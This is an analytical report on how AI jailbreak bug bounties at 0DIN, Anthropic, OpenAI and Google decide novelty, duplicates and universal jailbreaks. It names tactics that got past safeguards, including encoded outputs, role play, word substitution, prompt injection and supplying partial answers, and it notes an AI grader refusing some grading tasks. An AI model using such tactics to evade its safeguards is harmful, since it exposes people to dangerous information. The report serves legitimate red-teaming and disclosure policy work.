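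But Eddings gives little independent evidence that breadth indicates importance. He writes that the most valuable jailbreaks have always scored highest on JEF because they affect many vendors, models and subjects. Since 70% of the score measures this breadth, broad jailbreaks would score highly even if they were no more valuable in other ways. Better evidence would be a record of how long vendors took to stop narrow and broad jailbreaks, or how often each kind returned after a fix.

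A reusable tactic could also fail in a second category because a strong filter detects the subject, which may have happened in FAR.AI's biology tests. The result of the two-category test therefore depends partly on which subjects each vendor protects best.

A jailbreak can pass the test without containing any tactic that works across categories. If one technique works only for drugs and another only for copyrighted text, a prompt that combines them might work for both. 0DIN could check for this by removing each technique in turn, as researchers have done in experiments.

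A jailbreak can exploit a structural weakness without being distinct from other jailbreaks. The deeper a weakness is, the more jailbreaks are likely to exploit it, and competing objectives may be one such weakness. Two reports could both pass the two-category test and still use the same tactic.

The narrow jailbreaks that 0DIN now rejects may be the easiest to count. If a vendor can fix one with a specific change that leaves other jailbreaks unaffected, it is close to what the CVE rules treat as an independently fixable flaw. The new rule is defensible as a judgment about which bugs deserve a bounty, but it doesn't make the problem of duplicates any easier.

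The rule also requires a way to count categories. JEF lists both drug tests under "Illegal Substances", so passing both would presumably count as one category. It lists the nerve agent under "Harmful Substances" but anthrax under a separate heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A jailbreak that works on both weapons would seem to qualify, although they are arguably as similar as two illegal drugs.

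The available categories also differ between models. In June 2026, 0DIN didn't accept jailbreaks for illegal drugs on Anthropic's models, and it didn't pay for jailbreaks for illegal drugs or copyrighted text on Amazon's Nova. The same jailbreak could therefore meet the two-category rule on one model and fail it on another, even if both models gave the same answers.

### Checking a finding against hidden reports

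A researcher can search 0DIN's published reports to check whether a finding is new, but about 90% of all reports were hidden as of 19 November 2026. On that date, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* gave totals of 92 public and 832 hidden reports, including some about bugs other than jailbreaks.

0DIN's archive gained 55 hidden reports in 60 days, reaching 777 on 20 September 2026 and 795 on 22 October. The number of public reports, the ones available to outside researchers, was 92 on all three dates.

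If a new finding matched one report in the archive, and every report was equally likely to be that one, a search of the public reports would find the match about 10% of the time. The chance is probably lower for a jailbreak that still works, because 0DIN publishes a model bug only once it no longer has much effect. The public list therefore consists largely of jailbreaks that vendors have already weakened, and a working jailbreak is more likely to match one that 0DIN is still withholding.

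0DIN's paying customers can see hidden reports, with what it calls "hundreds of days of early access". Becoming a customer probably wouldn't help a bounty hunter, because the terms exclude anyone who has a business relationship with Mozilla. As a result, most people who can compare a finding with the full archive can't claim a bounty for it.

Secrecy makes sense because publishing a working jailbreak would help people who want to misuse a model, and because vendors need time to respond. But it also means that researchers can submit duplicates through no fault of their own. Someone who independently discovers a medium-severity jailbreak eight days after the first report may have done just as much work as the first person, with no way of knowing that the report existed.

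Secrecy also makes 0DIN's decisions hard to check. Its terms don't require it to identify the earlier report when it calls a new one a duplicate. If it accepts a report as original, outsiders can't tell whether a hidden report describes the same tactic in other words. They also can't work out 0DIN's unwritten matching rule from its decisions, because most of the reports it compared are missing from the public list.

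It can be hard to establish that a bug is "non-public". The low-severity rule excludes bugs disclosed "through any channels", which could include research papers, code repositories and forum posts, and nobody can search all of these. The answer would also depend on whether the whole jailbreak or only its tactics must match an earlier disclosure. Most of FAR.AI's primitives were already public, so a jailbreak assembled from them would consist almost entirely of public tactics, even if nobody had used that exact combination before.

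0DIN could make its decisions easier to check without revealing any prompts. It could give a researcher the case number, submission date and taxonomy labels of the earlier report it considers a match. The labels wouldn't prove that the match was correct, as the forensic reports show, but the researcher could compare the two reports in full if 0DIN later published the earlier one. It could also publish a few pairs of old reports whose jailbreaks no longer work, with its decision on each pair and the reason. Researchers would then know whether a new persona, document format or encoding is enough for a full bounty.

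## Bounties for universal jailbreaks and programmes that exclude jailbreaks

0DIN accepts many kinds of jailbreak, so it has to compare each report with a growing archive. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay for jailbreaks, but their largest rewards are for universal ones, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Each company tests for universality with a fixed list of questions and can check the answers without knowing about earlier jailbreaks. It still has to decide whether the prompts someone used on different questions count as one jailbreak, and whom to pay when two people succeed.

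### Anthropic's early tests

In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. A jailbreak would count as universal if it made the model answer a defined number of harmful questions. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement what "novel" meant, and promised detailed instructions only to participants.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with the same maximum reward. Constitutional Classifiers filter a model's input and output. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A prototype protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break it. A single jailbreak had to obtain detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody managed this,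 so Anthropic never had to decide whether a winning jailbreak was novel. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so the result is a poor guide to what a usable system can withstand.

In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Two days into the challenge, it offered $10,000 to the first entrant to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two. Different entrants won the two prizes, and Anthropic then paid the other two as well, for a total of $55,000.

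### Sorting the four winners

Anthropic judged that only the team had a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's jailbreak "borderline-universal" and decided that the other two entrants did not meet the contest's criteria, although they too had obtained detailed answers to every question.

A universal jailbreak can't use identical text for all eight prompts, because the question changes. Anthropic therefore had to decide which changes only inserted a new question and which produced a new jailbreak. The borderline entrant had made "nontrivial modifications" for some questions. Suppose someone uses a role-play story throughout, gives the character a different profession for each question and asks for an encoded answer to the last two. If only the question may change, this is several jailbreaks. If the details of the story may also change, the first six prompts are one jailbreak, and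 whether the last two belong with them depends on how the encoding is treated. The three story-based reports posed the same problem, but here it arises within a single submission.

Someone who sends three similar reports to 0DIN wants them to count as different tactics, while someone trying to show that a jailbreak is universal wants all the prompts to count as one tactic. If a company used one published rule for both decisions, nobody could argue for a narrow definition of a tactic in one case and a broad one in the other.

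The borderline entrant also fed parts of the answer into the prompt to pass the last question, which makes it less clear how much of the harmful information came from the model. Supplying the beginning of an answer is a familiar tactic, but an attacker who has to supply technical content must already know some of it and find new content for each question. A technique can therefore be reusable as an idea and still fail a test of universality.

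Anthropic used Claude as an automated grader, which compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and judged whether the two shared enough details. The grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that a better grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. This kind of grader can assess whether a model has answered a question, but it doesn't determine whether eight prompts count as the same jailbreak.

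The most successful strategies in the challenge included encodings that got past the output filter, role play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection (text written so that the model treats it as an instruction). Encodings, role play and word substitution were already well-known tactics. The contest only required an entrant to be first. If the winners relied on these strategies, a rule that also required a new tactic might have left Anthropic with no one to pay.

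### What "novel" could mean to Anthropic

Anthropic has since raised its rewards. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for "verified universal jailbreaks" of classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, offers up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak" that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted participants receive the questions in confidence. The size of the reward depends on an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, not how original the jailbreak is.

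The public terms do not define "novel" and include no rule on duplicates. Participants may get fuller instructions, but they have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which would prevent them from publishing those instructions.

Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public platforms, and lists encouraging such reports among the programme's aims. A jailbreak forwarded from a forum is neither the sender's invention nor new to the world. If Anthropic pays for these reports under the same terms, "novel" can only mean new to Anthropic. If it accepts them without paying, it could be using a much stricter definition.

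The definition matters more here than in a contest with a single prize, because Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each novel jailbreak. Anthropic also keeps changing the system under attack. Participants get free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers, whereas the classifiers in the 2025 challenge stayed the same all week. A participant might win a reward in March, then get through again in May with a different story after Anthropic retrains its classifiers in April. The second jailbreak could count as new because the retrained classifiers failed to stop it, but in FAR.AI's terms it would be another variant of the same composite.

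Anthropic is much more explicit about ordinary software bugs. Under the May 2026 policy for its public security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, it pays only for the first reproducible report of a bug and pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

The policy also uses the word "duplicate" unusually broadly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands, and researchers had found ways around this step. Anthropic was working on a general fix and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Two reports could therefore count as duplicates because of a fix that did not exist when the researchers wrote them. This is defensible for software, since engineers can check whether the planned code closes a particular hole. If Anthropic applied the same approach to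 jailbreaks, it could announce a better classifier and close as duplicates all reports of jailbreaks that the classifier might block.

### OpenAI's prize for the first success

OpenAI pays whoever succeeds first, so it has mostly avoided comparing tactics. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to find one prompt that obtained answers to all ten, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The first to do so would receive $25,000. The first team to obtain all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial successes.

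OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, reduced the challenge to five biology questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI again offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to pass, with smaller awards at its discretion, but no longer listed a separate prize for using several prompts.

The one-prompt rule makes it much easier to decide what counts as the same jailbreak. Participants can't adapt the story to each question or add an encoding when the first version fails, so OpenAI doesn't have to judge whether such changes are trivial. But the rule also seems to exclude attacks that need several messages, such as gradual escalation, which attackers outside the contest have no reason to avoid. The $10,000 prize in the GPT-5 programme partly made up for this limitation by letting a team use a different prompt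 for each question.

Paying the first full success then settles most disputes between participants, because the earlier submission wins whether two people submit the same prompt or completely different tactics. OpenAI needs a grader and a record of when each submission arrived, but no taxonomy or archive.

OpenAI may learn less as a result. Suppose the first winner uses a story and another participant succeeds the next day with an unrelated encoding. The encoding could reveal a separate weakness, which would be more useful than a third or fourth version of the story, but the participant who found it could receive only a discretionary award. Participants who suspect that someone has already won also have less reason to continue, and they may be unable to find out because the non-disclosure agreement covers all findings and communications. Since there can be only one main winner, the number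 of winners doesn't show how many different tactics would have worked.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the challenge into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. The higher reward applied to GPT-5.6 and, until testing ended on 27 July, to GPT-5.5. OpenAI offered it for "a universal jailbreak" and did not repeat that only the first success would earn it. It also did not restate the number of questions or the one-prompt rule for GPT-5.6, but it may have kept all of these conditions in the instructions for participants.

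A single prize wouldn't suit a permanent programme, since people would have little reason to take part after the first win. But if OpenAI now pays every participant who passes, it needs a rule on duplicates. Otherwise a second participant could change one word of the winning prompt and claim another $50,000, or two friends could submit the same discovery separately and both be paid.

### How much a list of questions can test

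A longer list of questions makes it harder for a jailbreak to count as universal. If a jailbreak obtains an acceptable answer to each question with probability $p$, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all $n$ questions with one attempt at each is $p^n$.

| Success rate per question | Passes 5 questions | Passes 8 questions | Passes 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
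| 90% | 59% | 43% | 35% |
| 98% | 90% | 85% | 82% |

A jailbreak that just meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold would therefore pass a five-question test about four times as often as a ten-question test. In practice, the questions will differ in difficulty, and a jailbreak that fails on one hard question may fail on it every time.

Repeated attempts can matter even more than the number of questions. If a participant may try each question $k$ times and needs only one success per question, the chance of passing becomes

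$$\left(1 - (1-p)^k\right)^n$$

A jailbreak that works 75% of the time has about an 85% chance of passing all ten questions if it gets three attempts at each, compared with 6% if it gets one. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge could retry as often as they liked, so they could pass all eight questions even if their jailbreak was unreliable. This may be the right test for a persistent attacker.

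OpenAI's current programme and Anthropic's paid one both concentrate on biology, so "universal" there means working on many questions in one field. A jailbreak that earned $35,000 from Anthropic could therefore be too narrow for 0DIN's two-category rule. One that worked on drugs and copyrighted text could satisfy that rule but earn nothing from Anthropic.

### Why OpenAI and Google leave jailbreaks out

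When OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks and referred interested researchers to its private campaigns on particular harms. It gave little explanation beyond ruling out ways around its content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat information easily found with a search engine.

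These examples show why OpenAI does not want to pay for trivial jailbreaks, but they don't justify refusing to pay for one that reveals dangerous information. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that provide a direct path to harming users and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition resembles the test in ordinary software of whether a flaw can be fixed independently, which most jailbreaks would probably not meet.

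Google gave fuller reasons. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, apparently from late 2024, explains why its reward programme for AI products had excluded jailbreaks from the start:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess.
- It is hard to "deduplicate different jailbreaks" under a policy in which the first reporter wins.
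- A model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and stopping them all may be infeasible.

The first reason is convincing when a model insults a user who asked it to. It is much weaker for the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for, because the people a biological weapon would harm are not in the chat.

Google's point about infinity holds for prompts, but FAR.AI's variants show that a huge number of prompts can come from a modest number of tactics. Google could reward new tactics without paying for every prompt, but it would then need a way to recognise a new tactic, which raises its concern about duplicates again.

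That concern is the most serious of the three for an open-ended bounty, because a programme that rewards the first report has to tell new jailbreaks from duplicates. OpenAI's biology challenge avoids the difficulty by awarding its prize for completing a task rather than for discovering a new tactic. Google could do the same for a few kinds of serious harm, so its objection only rules out paying the first reporter of every jailbreak.

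Google also described the difficulty of reproducing reports. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so when staff fail to reproduce a report, they can't tell whether the report is wrong or the jailbreak works only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, they would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A company that can't reproduce a jailbreak will struggle to tell whether it matches an earlier one.

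At the time, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to assess their impact and remove duplicates. A grant pays for research, so two recipients could presumably find the same tactic without disputing who should be paid.

Jailbreaks were still out of scope a year later. In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a dedicated Google reward programme for AI vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, although Google encourages people to report them.

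Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and choose a label, or submit a legal complaint. Neither option lets the user describe the method used to get the answer. Google may therefore receive many examples of harmful output without learning which tactics produced them, and that would make duplicates even harder to recognise.

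Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude issues the company already knows about. How many jailbreaks this would exclude depends on whether they are compared by technique or by individual prompt, because Google certainly knows about role play but can't know every story people will use.

### How quickly a company can fix a jailbreak

Google has also defended its exclusion by arguing that fixing such issues takes long-term work, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. An episode from June 2026 supports each side in part. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access to it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique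 more than 99% of the time.

So a company can act quickly when it has a strong reason to. But the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, and the 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Other ways of getting the same help might need different fixes, so Google may still be right that jailbreaks as a whole require long-term work.

The dispute was partly about severity. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it considered the jailbreak minor because it unlocked only routine defensive work. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of them. Like 0DIN's two-category rule, these categories don't help to identify duplicates, because they describe what a jailbreak obtains.

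### Severity without novelty

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Scores on four criteria determine a level from 0 to 4:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different attacks it helps with
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
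- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

As in 0DIN's score, novelty is not a criterion, and discoverability works almost in the opposite direction. A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took a specialist months to find and that a trusted reporter has kept secret gets zero. Of two otherwise equal jailbreaks, the one copied from a forum is therefore rated more severe, although the other is more likely to earn a reward for novelty. Both judgments make sense, because a company needs to respond quickly to a jailbreak anyone can use but learns more from one it has never seen.

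Capability gain is measured against existing tools, not against earlier jailbreak tactics. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw before anyone knew about it would have scored highly. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero if it revealed nothing else. That would put it at level 0 whatever its other scores, even if the tactic were completely original.

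Anthropic accepts reports of such jailbreaks for Fable 5 through a separate channel. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so a researcher loses no money if theirs is called a duplicate, but may still care about the credit.

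Other companies may adopt something similar. Kumari reports in *AI jailbreak* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has released the first version of a framework for measuring the severity of jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards. A shared scale would make it easier to compare how seriously companies treat a report, but each company would still need its own way to decide whether it had seen the tactic before.

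### The programmes compared

The table covers the rules that the companies have made public. Participants in the private programmes may receive more detailed ones.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Test of success | Public rule on duplicates | What others can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN | Each original jailbreak | Two categories of content and a minimum answer quality | Later reports earn less or share a bounty | Reports on jailbreaks that no longer have much effect |
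| Anthropic, public challenge (2025) | First pass, and first pass with a universal jailbreak | Detailed answers to eight questions | First success wins; Anthropic added further prizes | Winners' names and a short list of strategies |
| Anthropic, biology bounty (March 2026) | Each "novel, universal jailbreak" | Detailed answers to confidential questions | None | No jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without Anthropic's consent |
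| Anthropic, cyber channel (July 2026) | No payment | Draft severity scale | None | Findings, once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | First single prompt; first team with several prompts | Answers to ten questions | First success wins | Findings are confidential |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | First single prompt | Answers to five questions | First success wins | Findings are confidential |
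| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | A universal jailbreak | A set biosafety challenge | None | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI reward programme (October 2025) | No reward for jailbreaks | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A company that excludes jailbreaks from its own bounty can still pay for attacks on its models elsewhere. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants attack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as a web page. This is indirect prompt injection, which differs from a jailbreak because the victim is usually another person who is using the agent. Google's concern about attacks that affect only the attacker's own session therefore doesn't apply.

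Gray Swan planned to release new attack scenarios each week until 2 November. Set scenarios let an organiser decide in advance what participants must achieve, much as OpenAI does with its questions. The organiser still faces the problem of duplicates if it also wants to know how many different tactics participants found. Gray Swan also runs private competitions for AI companies, with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

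### Secrecy and the checking of novelty

Anthropic bars participants in its biology bounty from disclosing jailbreaks without permission, even after it has resolved them. There is a good argument for this. A jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model, and nobody can withdraw instructions for obtaining dangerous information once they are online.

The same argument is also a reason to warn the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it legally unclear whether participants may do so under the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI require. In its ordinary security bounty, by contrast, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

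Participants are even less able than 0DIN's researchers to check whether a jailbreak is novel. They have no public list of earlier reports to search and can't ask other participants, whose identities are confidential. Anthropic decides at its own discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies also have a reason to understate the severity of successful jailbreaks, because they like to advertise that their models resisted outside testing. Both writers have an interest in better terms for researchers, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organisation tests models. Still, a company that grades attacks on its own product by a secret rubric has a clear conflict of interest.

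They propose that agreements continue to cover harmful answers and full prompts, but leave researchers free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This would give the public a better idea of how often safeguards fail. It would help less with duplicates, because a general description is usually too broad. "Role play with an encoded answer" could describe both a jailbreak that Anthropic paid for last year and a new one that gets past its latest classifiers. The details that would distinguish them may be unsafe to publish.

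Public reports can therefore show that a broad tactic is old, but they often can't show that a particular version of it is new. A reader of Anthropic's account of its 2025 challenge, for example, can learn that encodings and role play worked, but not whether a given role-play jailbreak matches one of the winners'.

An outside reviewer with confidential access to the reports could judge duplicates better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals about severity, and that expert could also review disputed duplicates. They also propose a central organisation that would receive jailbreak reports for all companies, inform those affected and pay bounties from a shared fund. Its archive would be much larger than any one company's, so it could recognise when a jailbreak reported to one company had already been reported to another. Software security has had such a coordinator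 since 1988, and FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends it reports about AI systems.

A larger archive would also produce more possible matches, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't propose a rule for judging them. The central organisation would have to decide, for instance, whether the second company should pay for a jailbreak that was new to it but not to the first. Both researchers should get a full reward if a jailbreak only has to be new to the company. If it has to be new to the shared archive, the second researcher loses the reward because of a report that neither they nor the second company had seen.

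When a company receives a jailbreak report, it could publish the report's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text. If the company later rejected another report as a duplicate, it could show the earlier one to a reviewer, who would recompute the hash and confirm that the text had existed on the stated date. This would prevent the company from inventing an earlier report to avoid paying. The reviewer would still have to read both reports and decide whether a different story or an added encoding makes the second one new.
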